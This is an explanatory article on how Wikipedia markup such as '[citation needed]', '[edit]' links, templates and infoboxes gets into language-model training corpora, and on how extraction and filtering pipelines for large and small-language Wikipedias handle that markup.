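# Wikipedia and wiki-software markup in the output of language models

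## The text that wiki software and editors add to an article

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia written by volunteers that almost anyone can edit. In December 2025, it had over 66 million articles across all languages, around 7 million of them in English (Pew Research Center, 2026). Developers have trained language models, the programs behind chatbots, on these articles for years. A Wikipedia page also contains text that isn't part of the article itself, such as "[edit]" links beside the headings, "[citation needed]" tags after some claims, boxes at the top about missing sources, and lines in the page's code that most readers never see. Such text is *wiki residue* when it remains in training text or appears in a model's output.

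Most leftover wiki text in model output is clutter, but "[citation needed]" is unusual because it reflects a real rule about sourcing. A model that writes the tag may have learned the rule or may only have learned to put that string after certain sentences, and a single output isn't enough to tell which.

A model's *pretraining corpus* is the very large body of text from which it first learns to predict what comes next. A *base model* has had only that training; developers turn it into an assistant afterwards. Models read and write in *tokens*, units of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Wikipedia's text can enter a corpus through a *dump*, a downloadable file of a wiki's pages, usually in the markup that editors type. It can also enter through a *crawl*, a collection of web pages that a program fetches automatically, in the form a browser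 would receive. An *extractor* is a program that turns either one into plain text.

### From wikitext to the screen

Editors write articles in *wikitext*, the markup language of *MediaWiki*, the software that runs Wikipedia and other sites. Double square brackets make a link, and double braces call a *template*, a reusable piece of wikitext stored on its own page. MediaWiki stores the editor's text and builds a web page from it. It replaces each template call with the template's contents, fills in the values the editor supplied, and does the same for any templates nested inside it. It then converts the result into HTML, the language of web pages, and a component called a skin puts the site's menus, labels and footer around the article. The reader's browser draws the page using stylesheets, which are files in a language called CSS that set the size and position of each element and can hide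 elements.

Wikipedia editors can mark a claim they doubt with the "Citation needed" template. In the example from the template's documentation, an editor types `Humphrey Bogart was an avid snooker player.{{Citation needed|date=July 2025}}`, and the reader sees a small raised "[citation needed]" after the full stop, with no space before it. The editor can add a reason, which some browsers show when the mouse hovers over the tag. If the editor leaves out the date, a bot (an automated account) soon adds it.

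New editors have to learn that a page looks different when they edit it, as LitWiki's *Help:Maintenance template removal*, a copy of Wikipedia's help page, explains at some length. An extractor produces a third version of the page, which keeps text that the stylesheet hides from readers, unless the programmer has written a rule to drop the element containing it.

| Item | In the wikitext | On an ordinary screen | In text extracted from the HTML |
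|---|---|---|---|
| Citation tag | `{{Citation needed}}` | small raised tag after the claim | "player.[citation needed]" |
| Section edit link | nothing | "[edit]" beside each heading | "[edit]" joined to the heading or to the next sentence |
| Update link | `{{As of}}` | only the date | "As of June 2023[update]" |
| Jump links | nothing | nothing, until a keyboard user reaches them | "Jump to navigation Jump to search" |
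| Stub notice | a stub template | a line at the foot of the article | the same line, as a normal sentence |
| Cleanup banner | `{{Unreferenced}}` and similar | a box above the text or section | the box's sentences, whole or in part |
| Infobox | a template with named fields | a table beside the opening paragraphs | field names and values in a row |
| Navigation-box letters | only the name of the box's template | a tiny "v t e" in the box's title bar | "v t e" |
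| Print footer | nothing | nothing | "Retrieved from" and the page's address |

The rows with nothing in the wikitext column help identify where a model's training text came from. MediaWiki adds "[edit]" and "Retrieved from" only when it builds a page, so a wikitext dump does not contain them as interface text. A model that writes them has almost certainly learned from rendered pages, either crawled or copied out of a browser. Double braces suggest a dump or one of the many help pages that display template code. The bracketed form of "[citation needed]" also suggests rendered pages, because a dump holds only the template call, which conversion programs often drop, although people also type the tag by hand as a joke. These inferences about likely sources rest on how the software works and do not require inspecting a particular model's training data.

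### What the software inserts

MediaWiki puts an "[edit]" link at each section heading so that an editor can open that section alone. In an October 2021 archive copy of Wikipedia's article *Citation needed*, the extracted headings read "Usage in Wikipedia[edit]" and "Usage outside Wikipedia[edit]". In another copy of the article, the link appears one line lower, and the paragraph begins "[edit]The tag was first used". The link's position probably depends on how the HTML nests it and where the extractor breaks lines. A model would learn "[edit]" as the end of a heading from the first copy and as the start of a sentence from the second.

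Jump links help people who navigate a page by keyboard or listen to it through a screen reader. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the bug tracker for MediaWiki, a developer connected them with an accessibility rule that a page should offer a way to skip blocks repeated from page to page. Sighted mouse users don't need the links, so the stylesheet hides them. The Phabricator bug report *#jump-to-nav links make absolutely positioned elements jump* describes the method used at the time, which set the links' height to zero and hid the overflow, and adds that the links "are always present in the source for anonymous users". A crawler normally doesn't log in, so the source it downloads includes them.

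The wording of the jump links roughly dates a page. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement accessibility jump links with pure CSS* (2018) records that the older links used three separate messages, "Jump to:", "navigation" and "search", and a short script that opened the block when a user tabbed into it. The developers then moved this function into the skins and CSS. The 2021 archive copy has the newer pair, "Jump to navigation" and "Jump to search". The links can also become visible, and one Wikimedia Phabricator user complained that both had suddenly appeared at the top of all Wikipedia articles.

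MediaWiki adds a "Retrieved from" line to articles so that printed copies show the page's address, and a separate stylesheet controls what is printed. In one copy of that stylesheet, Debian's *wikiprintable.css* (2017), a rule makes the footer line visible, while the section edit links are hidden under the programmer's comment "Hide UI stuff" (UI is the user interface). Wikimedia Phabricator's *Vector now shows printfooter on all page views* (2020) reports that in July 2020 the line began to appear on every page in Vector, one of MediaWiki's skins. The fix was to restore a container element around the line, which the stylesheet needs in order to hide it. The fault made little difference to extractors that ignore stylesheets, since the words are in the page's HTML even when the line is hidden.

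The letters "v t e" come from navigation boxes, the tables of related links at the foot of many articles. They stand for "view", "talk" and "edit", as template documentation on the EyeWire wiki explains, and link to the template that makes the box, the template's discussion page and its edit form. According to documentation that Festipedia has copied, the links let an editor change the box from where they found it, without tracing which template produced it. The letters come with every box of this type that an editor puts on a page.

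Citation templates add a less familiar kind of automatic text. They check the fields that an editor fills in and, when they find a problem, print a message that reads as if another editor wrote it. The October 2021 copy of the "Citation needed" article has one in its reference list, "Cite journal requires |journal= (help)", and a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Citation needed* has another, about a "deprecated archival service".

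### What editors place

Infoboxes resemble commentary less than the other additions do. An editor fills named fields in a template (developer, release date, licence), and MediaWiki lays them out as a table. The values are part of the article's content. The leftover text consists of field names, equals signs and vertical bars in a dump, or labels that run into the prose in extracted HTML.

"[update]" comes from a template that editors put on statements likely to go out of date. The template files the article under the relevant month or year so that someone can come back to it. The link is meant for maintainers, and other readers see only an ordinary phrase such as "As of June 2023". Editors can reveal the link by adding the CSS on Wikipedia's "As of" page to their personal stylesheets. The extracted copy that begins its paragraph with "[edit]" also contains "As of June 2023[update]", in the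 sentence that gives the number of pages carrying "[citation needed]".

Stub notices and cleanup banners apply to a whole article or section. A stub notice marks an article as very short and includes an invitation to expand it. A cleanup banner marks a fault. For example, `{{Unreferenced}}` marks an article that cites no sources. Extractors handle banners badly, and some extracted articles begin with the words "This article needs", with the rest of the banner missing.

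Wikipedia's print rules exclude much of this text. A copy of them in AntWiki's *MediaWiki:Print.css* leaves message boxes, navigation boxes and section edit links off the printed page. The rules were designed for paper and extractors don't have to follow them, but they are a rough guide to what the people who run a wiki consider separate from the article.

### The spread of "[citation needed]"

The tag is usually said to have first appeared in 2006. The March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article takes that year from a 2022 book by Zachary McDowell and Matthew Vetter. The article credits the template to a user called Ta bu shi da yu, but the footnote for that credit cites the template page with the date 15 June 2005. If that date is right, the template is at least half a year older than its reported first use.

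The counts also differ in that some are of articles and others are of pages, which include talk pages, drafts and project pages as well as articles. Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Citation Needed*, reported more than 350,000 articles with at least one tag in February 2019. Wikipedia's article on the phrase repeated that figure as a number of pages. Later versions of the article give more than 539,000 pages for June 2023 and more than 604,000 for June 2025, and the template documentation gives a similar figure of about 607,000 for July 2025. A May 2024 copy of Wikipedia's "Citation needed" page, an information page for editors, gives 520,608 tagged articles. This is the better number to compare with the 2019 count, since both are of articles, and it shows a rise of nearly half in about five years.

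Wikipedia describes the 2025 figure as "roughly 1% of all pages", which understates how common the tag is in articles, the text that matters for training. Wikipedia's "Size of Wikipedia" page listed 65,322,171 pages in March 2026, of which 7,154,495 were articles. The May 2024 count comes to about 7 percent when measured against articles alone.

Over much the same period, editors cleared most of the articles that carried a banner for having no sources, so the growth does not show a decline in sourcing. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, gives a peak of 314,663 such articles in December 2010 and about 39,000 at the start of a recent clean-up drive. The encyclopedia has grown, and tags can stay in place for months or years, but the counts don't show how much of the rise each explains. A bot was partly responsible for the 2010 peak, so even a maintenance tag may record one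 person's decision about a rule that a program then applied many times.

### Artefact and editorial norm

An *artefact* here is text that the software adds to the page automatically and that expresses nobody's judgement about the passage next to it. An *editorial norm* is a rule that writers follow for a reason. The norm behind "[citation needed]" is Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which requires sources for claims open to challenge. One way to distinguish artefacts from marks of an editorial norm is to consider what happens when somebody adds a good source for the sentence. "[citation needed]" should then be removed, while "[edit]" and "Retrieved from" stay.

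Editors can explain in detail when a sentence needs a citation. Redi and colleagues condensed the citation guidance of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias into 28 rules, asked 36 editors to explain their own decisions, and arrived at eight reasons for requiring a citation and five for not requiring one. Quotations, statistics and surprising claims need a citation, but common knowledge, the plot of a novel in the article about that novel, and claims sourced elsewhere in the article do not. They then had 35 English-language editors label sentences from the encyclopedia's best articles, with the citation marks removed. Of the valid sentences, 255 needed a citation and 80 did not. For roughly 80 percent of the 255, the editors' reason was that the sentence contained a historical fact, a direct quotation or a scientific fact.

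The "[citation needed]" tag is meant for only some unsourced claims. Editors are supposed to delete nonsense and to immediately remove unsourced contentious material about living people. They can mark a claim they believe is wrong with a separate template, `{{Dubious}}`. That leaves "[citation needed]" mostly for claims that may well be true and that somebody ought to be able to back up, so the tag should not be read as "false".

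The "citation needed" tag fits neither category neatly. A person chose to add it, in keeping with the norm, so it is not an artefact on the page. But finished prose does not satisfy the norm by carrying the tag. Editors on Wikipedia's "Citation needed" page define it as "a request for another editor to supply a source" and insist that it is never in itself an improvement to the article. A writer who has absorbed the norm cites a source, softens the claim or leaves it out, rather than writing the sentence and tagging it herself.

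In the copy of the article on the phrase "citation needed" that has the June 2023 count, the statement that Ta bu shi da yu created the template is itself tagged "[citation needed]". The March 2026 copy has a reference there instead, with a retrieval date of March 2025. A corpus would therefore contain either the tag or the reference, depending on which version it was built from.

An older, undated version of Wikipedia's "Citation needed" page advised readers to take "extra caution when using the flagged information". The 2024 version says that the tag may alert readers, but that many do not fully understand the community's processes. The tag can therefore serve as both a note to other editors and a warning to readers, and a language model sees only the text, which doesn't show which was intended.

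The tags also don't reliably show where the norm calls for a citation. Redi and colleagues extracted the optional reason field from more than 200,000 of them and grouped the entries by similarity. They found that editors often used the field for something else, such as broken links, dates or very general remarks, so they dropped it as a basis for their list of reasons. Earlier research that they cite found citation practice to be contextual and ad hoc. A footnote doesn't guarantee support either. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden and Ricci (2026) judged about 30 percent of the claims they annotated in article bodies to be unsupported by their publicly accessible sources. A model that learned to predict the tags perfectly would therefore predict where editors had complained, which only loosely matches where support is missing.

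## Converting Wikipedia's dumps into training text

In a Wikipedia dump, many dates, measurements, foreign phrases and people's ages are still template calls, because MediaWiki hasn't yet built the page. The simplest way to handle these calls when turning a dump into training text is to delete them all. This removes "[citation needed]", but also a good deal of the article's content.

### Templates as small programs

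Wikimedia Enterprise is the data service of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia. Its *Structured Contents Initiative* shows part of the wikitext for the article on the entertainer Josephine Baker beside the finished text. An editor has typed `{{death date and age|mf=yes|1975|04|12|1906|06|03}}` in the infobox, and the reader sees "April 12, 1975 (aged 68)". The number 68 isn't in the template call, so the template calculates it from the two dates, accounting for the fact that Baker died before her birthday that year.

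A template like this is in effect a small program. *MegaWika 2* (Barham, May and Van Durme, 2025), which presents a collection of Wikipedia articles and the sources they cite, describes the template system as having unlimited nesting, conditional logic and embedded scripts in the programming language Lua. A dump can include the templates' code, but a converter would have to run it, which means rebuilding a large part of MediaWiki.

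The names also vary between languages. Most infobox templates on the English Wikipedia have titles that begin with "Infobox", but there are many exceptions, and other Wikipedias have their own conventions. The prefix that marks a link to an image file also differs, and one language may use several. Barham and colleagues, working with 50 languages, had to compile lists of prefixes and infobox names using heuristics, links between languages and manual filtering. A cleaning rule that works well on English articles can therefore miss the same kind of text in other languages.

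### What the common tools do

WikiExtractor, by Giuseppe Attardi, is one of two free Python programs that many people use to convert the dumps. It reads a whole dump and writes out plain text. It normally goes through the dump once to collect the template definitions, then expands the template calls itself. Users can turn expansion off to save time, but this removes the templates from the text. WikiExtractor can't run Lua code in general, so it can't fully reproduce a template like Convert, which does its arithmetic in a Lua module. It keeps the visible words of links and drops tables and footnotes.

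The other program, mwparserfromhell (the "MediaWiki Parser from Hell"), is a library that programmers use to build their own converters. It turns wikitext into a tree in which each template, link and stretch of text is a separate object, so it can match closing braces to opening ones. It does not expand templates, and its standard plain-text function drops them. That function also reduces links to their visible words, but it keeps the contents of footnotes and table cells unless the programmer removes those elements first. A footnote that an editor typed by hand can then appear in the middle of a paragraph.

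Barham and colleagues used mwparserfromhell but still needed a lot of their own code to clean up the text, remove links to images and other media, find paragraph boundaries and split paragraphs into sentences. They left tables and infoboxes as raw wikitext, which they concede is "difficult to use at best", and they plan to look into using MediaWiki's own parser.

Barham and colleagues' English collection has 9.8 million pages from a May 2024 dump. English Wikipedia had only about 7.15 million articles almost two years later, so the collection probably includes pages that aren't articles. The researchers suggest that labels separating regular articles from talk pages and template pages would help users. The distinction matters for wiki residue because pages about templates display template code.

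How a converter treats footnotes also affects what a model can learn from "[citation needed]". On Wikipedia, the sentences around a tagged one usually have numbered notes, so a reader can see which claims have sources. If a converter removes both notes and tags, the text no longer distinguishes sourced claims from unsourced ones. If it removes only the notes, the tags remain, but the model can use only the wording and topic to predict where they belong.

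### One sentence converted several ways

Suppose that an invented article about a gun contains this wikitext:

```
{{Infobox weapon
| name = Harrow gun
| caliber = {{convert|37|mm|in|abbr=on}}
| designer = Ada Harrow
}}
The bore is {{convert|37|mm|in|abbr=on}} wide.{{Citation needed|date=July 2025}}
```

In a browser, the sentence reads "The bore is 37 mm (1.5 in) wide.[citation needed]", and a box beside it gives the gun's name, calibre and designer.

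A converter that deletes all templates and closes up the leftover spaces produces "The bore is wide." This sentence is grammatical, but it makes a different claim from the original, and nothing in it shows that a number is missing. The converter also removes the editor's request for a source. Searching the output for braces or "citation needed" would not reveal either loss.

Now suppose that the programmer deletes everything from each pair of opening braces to the nearest pair of closing braces. The nearest closing pair after `{{Infobox weapon` belongs to the Convert call inside the infobox, so the deletion stops too early and leaves this:

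```
| designer = Ada Harrow
}}
The bore is wide.
```

On Baker's page, the same rule would stop deleting after her date of birth and leave `| birth_place =`, followed by St. Louis and more of the infobox. Template code can get into a corpus this way even when its builder thinks all the templates are gone. The usual fix is to delete the innermost templates first and repeat until none are left, but that fails when an editor has forgotten a brace.

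Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues (2023) did expand some of the templates when they built *TempEL*, a dataset that links phrases to the Wikipedia articles they refer to, in ten yearly snapshots from 2013 to 2022. The page histories were available only as wikitext, so they could not start from finished pages. For templates they couldn't handle with regular expressions (patterns for matching text), they called the MediaWiki API, which lets a program use Wikipedia's own software to expand them. They then used regular expressions for the links, because existing online tools missed some unusual forms, and mwparserfromhell for the rest.

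Zaporojets and colleagues give "1.5 in" as the result of the Convert call used above. Convert normally displays both measurements, "37 mm (1.5 in)". Either they shortened the example or their pipeline kept only the converted value, in which case the text is accurate but isn't what the article's readers saw. They don't mention "[citation needed]", though mwparserfromhell would drop it by default if it reached that stage.

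The extraction stage, which included expanding templates through the API, took more than five days on a cluster with 80 processors. The API normally uses the current version of a template, so a request made in 2022 can give a 2013 article wording that it didn't have in 2013. Zaporojets and colleagues report that a few errors remain, mostly because editors made mistakes in the wikitext.

### Gaps left by deleted templates

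The Josephine Baker article has a template inside the brackets after her name: `({{née|'''McDonald'''}}; June 3, 1906 – April 12, 1975)`. If a converter deletes the template, the article begins "Freda Josephine Baker (; June 3, 1906 – April 12, 1975)". Editors often put pronunciation templates in the same place. Deleting one also leaves "(;", or "()" if the brackets held nothing else.

Later in the article, an editor has marked the name of a Paris music hall as French so that browsers and screen readers know which language it is in. The wikitext reads `revues of the {{lang|fr|[[Folies Bergère]]|italic=no}} in [[Paris]]`. Deleting the template leaves "revues of the in Paris". A cleanup rule can remove empty brackets, but it can't restore the missing name.

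These gaps are an awkward kind of residue because they contain no wiki text. A model trained on many biographies that begin this way could learn to write "(;" after a person's name, though this is an inference from the converted text and has not been measured here. The gaps also show a limit of filters that look for known strings. The filter used for C4, a large corpus of web pages, could remove "[citation needed]" because the exact string was known in advance.

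### FineWiki and rendered HTML

*FineWiki* (Penedo, 2025) avoids most of these problems by starting from HTML. The dataset has about 61.6 million pages in 325 languages, taken from Wikimedia Enterprise's HTML files of August 2025. In those files, MediaWiki has already expanded the templates, so Baker's maiden name and the width of the invented gun would both appear as ordinary text. Penedo chose HTML because large parts of a page are hard to reconstruct faithfully from wikitext.

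HTML contains unwanted text too, and Penedo removes much of it. He drops message boxes (including the cleanup banners above articles), navigation boxes, tables of contents and category lists. He also uses a list of headings for different languages and clues in the page's structure to drop most sections with headings such as "References", "See also" and "External links". He removes redirects and disambiguation pages, and moves infoboxes out of the text and into each page's metadata as pairs of labels and values.

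In his sample entry, on a Soviet tank corps, the wikitext starts with a short-description template and then an infobox, but the cleaned text starts with the article's title and the sentence "The 10th Tank Corps was a tank corps of the Red Army, formed twice."

Penedo describes *FineWiki* as a better-extracted version of wikimedia/wikipedia, a widely used 2023 dataset. He reports that the older dataset removes all tables and mathematical content. He keeps both because, he says, much of Wikipedia's knowledge is in its tables. This is his own account of the older dataset, but he provides a tool for comparing both datasets with the live pages. He gives no figures for how much wiki markup remains in either dataset.

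He warns that the extraction may be poor for some languages, because Wikipedias don't build their HTML in a standard way, and he advises users who need those languages to adapt his code. He also removes very short pages, unless they have an infobox, and pages in non-English Wikipedias that are mostly in English, partly because editors there have copied boilerplate pages from the English Wikipedia.

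Penedo's documentation doesn't cover inline tags such as "[citation needed]". They aren't message boxes, and they sit in the body of the article, so it's unclear from his list of removed elements whether they were removed. The dataset includes the original wikitext of a page where it is available, so anyone could check by picking the pages that call the "Citation needed" template and searching their cleaned text for the tag.

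The HTML would make the tags easy to find. In Wikimedia Enterprise's samples, a template's output is labeled with the template's name and the values the editor supplied, so a programmer could keep the measurements and drop the citation tags. An extractor still has to use this information. The HTML of Baker's page contains a hidden line, "American-born French entertainer (1906–1975)", which an extractor that didn't check for hidden text would place above the article's first sentence.

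One of the samples shows a section heading, "History", with no edit link beside it. A model that writes "[edit]" therefore more likely learned it from crawled web pages than from HTML files of this kind.

### Maintenance tags as data

Wikimedia Enterprise also publishes a version called Structured Contents, which puts the parts of each article in separate labelled fields. It released the first test version on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, in September 2024. That version left out lists, tables and references, and the *Dataset Card for Wikimedia Structured Wikipedia* warns that some sections may be empty because they contained only those elements. An update in May 2026 added the missing elements. The dataset now has about 7.6 million English articles and 2.9 million French ones.

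Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* argues that most builders of training corpora convert wikitext dumps to plain text with their own scripts and lose tables, infoboxes and citations. Wikimedia Enterprise has paid services to promote and gives no figures for the loss, but Penedo's complaint about the 2023 dataset and the Baker examples are consistent with its claim.

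According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Data Dictionary*, the plain text of a section excludes everything in HTML superscript and subscript elements. This should remove footnote numbers and "[citation needed]" tags, which Wikipedia displays as superscripts, but also any other superscripts and subscripts. If the exclusion works as described, an area of 5 km² becomes "5 km", and CO₂ (carbon dioxide) becomes "CO" (carbon monoxide).

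Some traces of the page layout survive in this format. In the sample of Baker's film credits, the table keeps its "Ref." column, but the column's cells are blank. A third-party copy of the dataset, *structured wikipedia*, has an article on a Greek election with a stray space before an apostrophe ("Venizelos ' Liberal Party"). In the same copy, the infobox for the year 1930 in Mandatory Palestine includes a row of arrows and neighbouring years, which are links to other articles. Separating the infobox from the prose moved this navigation text into a data field but did not remove it.

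Maintenance tags may be better recorded in data fields than left in the text. Wikimedia Enterprise's standard service, as distinct from Structured Contents, can count four templates in an article's wikitext: "Citation needed" and the templates for a disputed point of view, unclear wording and outdated material. A separate true-or-false field shows whether a version of the article has a citation tag. A developer who uses these fields can remove the tags from the text and still know that editors had raised doubts.

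Before it had these counts, the service used a regular expression to find "citation needed" in new versions of articles, a product manager explained on Wikimedia Phabricator. The manager suspected that this was too primitive for the long list of templates that mattered. One difficulty is that editors can call the same template by several names, and the point-of-view template had seven alternatives. The manager wanted the templates in the data because adding or removing one is a sign that an article has become less or more reliable. A converter that deletes the templates removes this evidence of editors' judgement from the training text.

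It isn't clear whether the files on Hugging Face include the counts. The standard service puts the counts in a group of fields called "version", and the Hugging Face files have a group with the same name. But Wikimedia Enterprise lists only information about the editor and a set of machine-learning scores in that group. Structured Contents also leaves out the list of a page's templates, so a developer couldn't get the information from that list.

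One of those scores estimates how many of an article's uncited sentences need a citation. Wikimedia Enterprise offers it in ten languages, including English and French. So the documentation for the Hugging Face files confirms that they include a model's estimate of missing citations, but not that they include a count of human editors' complaints.

A count for the whole article also can't show which sentence an editor doubted. MegaWika 2, a dataset by Barham and colleagues, lists each sentence's citations and, separately, its "citation needed" tags. For each tag, it gives the original template call, including any date, and the tag's position in the sentence. A developer can train a model on the plain sentences, put the tags back in, or use them as labels to test whether a model would mark the same places as needing a source.

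The citation lists are incomplete, which affects any such test. Barham and colleagues found that their program misses several families of citation templates, including the widely used `sfn`, which produces a short footnote with an author and page number. A sentence with such a footnote can appear in the data with neither a citation nor a tag, so it looks like an unsourced claim that editors let pass.

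## Small-language Wikipedias and template-made articles

Wiki residue is usually a few words in a long article on the English Wikipedia, but on some smaller Wikipedias it can be the only text on a page. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev et al., 2024) checked the non-English Wikipedias for repeated and misplaced text. Deleting pages whose text exactly matched another page's removed almost 60 percent of the articles in the Wikipedia for Yorùbá, a West African language. Many of the deleted pages contained only the Yorùbá word for "Reference".

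That word is a section heading. An editor probably created each page with an infobox, a footnote or two and a heading above the footnotes, and the conversion to plain text then dropped everything except the heading. This is a guess, but it fits Wikimedia Enterprise's warning that sections can end up empty if they held only tables or references. The page a Yorùbá reader sees may therefore be short but usable, even though only one word of it is in the training text.

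### Markup, near-empty pages and bot-made articles

Poor text in a small Wikipedia can reflect three different problems that are easy to confuse. Leftover markup, such as a stray `| birth_place =`, appears in an otherwise normal article. A near-empty page contains only a heading or a notice. A bot-made article is written by a program that inserts values from a database, for example of villages or beetles, into the same few sentences each time. People also call these articles template-made, but the template is a pattern of sentences and need not be a MediaWiki template.

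Strictly speaking, only leftover markup and near-empty pages are wiki residue. The sentences in a bot-made article are content, and they may well be true.

We can only infer what a model would learn from each. Leftover markup would teach it short runs of code, such as the field name that tends to follow a vertical bar. Near-empty pages would teach it that a document can begin with the word for "Reference" and end there. Thousands of one-word pages contain very few tokens, so they would probably have little effect on the model's general command of Yorùbá. They would mainly affect how the model starts a new document.

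A language model trained mostly on bot-made articles would learn to write grammatical sentences, but in only a few patterns, and it would tend to supply a figure wherever a pattern has a slot for one. It could write a well-formed entry about a village that doesn't exist, and a search for wiki strings would not detect the problem.

### What the audit removed

Tatariya and colleagues used filters that developers normally apply to noisy web pages. They first removed characters from scripts that a language doesn't officially use, which came to 3.37 percent of all characters. About 6 percent of the Assamese Wikipedia was in characters from other scripts, and many of its articles were almost entirely in English. Language-identification programs may miss this misplaced English, because the ones that cover all of Wikipedia's languages were mostly trained on Wikipedia and may have learned it as examples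 of Assamese.

The script filter misses English articles in any Wikipedia that uses the Latin alphabet. It also deletes foreign names and references from good articles, along with the brackets left empty, so some of the 3.37 percent was useful text.

Exact duplicates made up only 1.01 percent of articles across all the editions, which makes Yorùbá an extreme case. Near-duplicates made up 28.33 percent of articles but only 8.18 percent of characters, because the repeated articles tend to be short. One near-duplicate pair is the Yorùbá articles on the Baluch people and the Baluchi language, which are largely the same except that the language article has an extra panel of data. In total, the filters removed about 30 percent of the articles and 12 percent of the text.

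Most of those articles probably weren't wiki residue. Tatariya and colleagues found that editions with a higher share of bot-made articles, according to an earlier estimate, also tended to have a higher share of near-duplicates (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect). By that estimate, bots had created 99 percent of articles in Cebuano and 90 percent in Waray, both languages of the Philippines, and 68 percent in Swedish. The exact duplicates, which were typically placeholders, are closer to residue in the strict sense, but they were rare outside a few editions.

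The researchers then used a clustering program to sort the editions into four quality tiers, based on the share of each edition's articles and the share of its characters that survived the filters. Tier 1 editions lost the least. An edition's size was a poor guide to its tier. Tier 1 includes German, but also Hausa, Igbo and Tigrinya. Swedish is in Tier 3 with Yorùbá, and Cebuano, with about 6 million articles, is in Tier 4. The tiers measure repetition and foreign scripts, so an edition full of varied but badly translated articles could still rank well.

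### Seven South Slavic editions

*Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (Škorić and Palma, 2026) gives article counts at several stages of the work, from which one can estimate how much near-empty pages and repetitive articles each contribute. Škorić and Palma started from dumps dated 1 April 2026 in seven languages. The Wikipedias ranged from 97,437 articles in Bosnian to 712,843 in Serbian. They also processed sister projects such as Wikisource, a library of existing texts. The Slovenian Wikisource yielded 61.4 million words, almost as many as the Slovenian Wikipedia.

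Their cleaning program works in five stages:

1. Regular expressions remove the commonest markup, and mwparserfromhell parses the remaining wikitext.
2. The program moves category names out of the text and into a separate list.
3. It deletes comments and most templates, and reduces links and tables to their readable words. A few templates that hold prose, such as those for poems and block quotations, keep their contents.
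4. It deletes unwanted sections and numbers the headings that remain.
5. It clears up leftover tags, template fields and codes such as `__TOC__`, which marks a table of contents.

The fourth stage would catch the Yorùbá pages. Škorić and Palma drop sections whose titles are on a fixed list, such as "References", "Gallery" and "External links", along with their equivalents in each language. They also drop any section that has only a heading. For Wikiquote, a collection of quotations, they instead keep only sections with titles such as "Quotes" or "Sourced". The cleaning program also numbers the headings ("1", "1.1" and so on), so a model trained on this corpus could learn numbering that the editors didn't type.

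Cleaning reduced the seven Wikipedias from about 2.17 million articles to 1.47 million, a loss of almost a third that Škorić and Palma don't explain. The most likely cause is a rule that discards texts under 80 characters, since a page can have a large infobox and almost no prose. If so, near-empty pages are common in these editions too, especially in Serbo-Croatian, which lost 52 percent of its articles.

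The next phase looks for articles that share too much wording. The program lowercases the text and replaces digits with placeholders. It then compares articles within the same category by their *trigrams*, or runs of three consecutive words. The similarity of two articles is the number of trigrams they share divided by the number of different trigrams in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

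For example, the invented articles "Lipa is a village in Bosnia with 212 people" and "Brod is a village in Bosnia with 845 people" have seven trigrams each. With the digits replaced, they share six of their eight distinct trigrams, so their similarity is 0.75. With the original numbers, they would share four of ten and score 0.4, and the program would not record the pair because it records only similarities above 0.5.

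Comparing so many pairs exactly would take too long, so the program estimates their similarity with MinHash, which reduces each article to a short list of numbers. The program uses only the first 500 words and symbols of an article and skips articles of more than 2,000 words, on the assumption that few of those are template-made.

Each article's final score is the average of its three highest similarities, counting any missing ones as zero. An article with one identical twin and no other close match should therefore score about 0.33, while one of a hundred near-identical village articles might score 0.9. The program sorts the scores, finds the point where the curve bends most sharply, and deletes every article above it. This can remove every article in a near-identical group, whereas ordinary deduplication keeps one copy.

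The table gives the results, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts. The last column gives the tier from the audit by Tatariya and colleagues.

| Wikipedia | Articles in the dump | After cleaning | After the similarity filter | Articles the filter removed | Words the filter removed | Audit tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 712,843 | 528,932 | 224,439 | 58% | 62% | 3 |
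| Serbo-Croatian | 461,454 | 221,523 | 121,985 | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| Bosnian | 97,437 | 76,426 | 46,472 | 39% | 18% | 2 |
| Macedonian | 160,051 | 112,888 | 93,274 | 17% | 9% | 2 |
| Slovenian | 197,089 | 137,994 | 119,566 | 13% | 3% | 1 |
| Croatian | 230,550 | 151,761 | 140,346 | 8% | 3% | 1 |
| Bulgarian | 308,972 | 243,675 | 230,433 | 5% | 2% | 1 |

The two studies agree closely on which editions are most repetitive. The audit used a much stricter threshold for near-duplicates (a similarity of 0.85) and also counted foreign scripts, but its tiers put the editions in the same order as the share of articles that Škorić and Palma removed from each.

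Serbian is unusual even in this group. Škorić and Palma write in their discussion that it lost nearly half its articles and around 58 percent of its words, but their counts give 58 percent of articles and 62 percent of words. The deleted Serbian articles averaged about 725 words, compared with about 600 for those that remained and only 86 for the deleted Serbo-Croatian articles. The deleted Serbian articles were therefore not stubs, at least after conversion. This may be because the cleaning program keeps the words and figures from tables, which could make a bot-made article about a town quite long, but the researchers give no examples that would show whether this happened.

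They also don't report checking the deleted articles by hand. People write formulaic articles too, such as those about football seasons, and the filter would treat those the same way. They do compare Serbian Wikipedia with a general corpus of Serbian, using the corpus's 100 most common words. The distance between the two, where zero means identical frequencies, was 0.72 before the filter and 0.27 after it. The deleted articles therefore had a very unusual mix of words, though this doesn't establish that bots wrote them. A model trained on them would have learned distorted frequencies for the most common Serbian words.

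### Models trained on the filtered text

Unlike Škorić and Palma, Tatariya and colleagues trained models on their corpora, in three experiments that compared the raw Wikipedias with the filtered ones.

The researchers first trained small models from scratch in 50 languages, with about 10 million parameters each, and tested how well they could sort sentences by topic. Most scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by less than 0.05. The averages for Tiers 1 and 2 didn't change, and Tier 3 fell from 0.67 to 0.66. Cebuano improved most, from 0.39 to 0.51. Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, fell from 0.27 to 0.15. Its Wikipedia has only about 13,000 articles and the filters removed more than half, which the researchers suggest left too little text.

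For the second experiment, they continued training XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, on Wikipedias it hadn't been trained on. This time filtering helped Acehnese, which scored 0.53 against 0.45 with the raw text, though the raw score varied a good deal between runs. On a reading test with four answer choices per question, filtering raised the models' average score from 0.25, the score expected from guessing, to 0.30.

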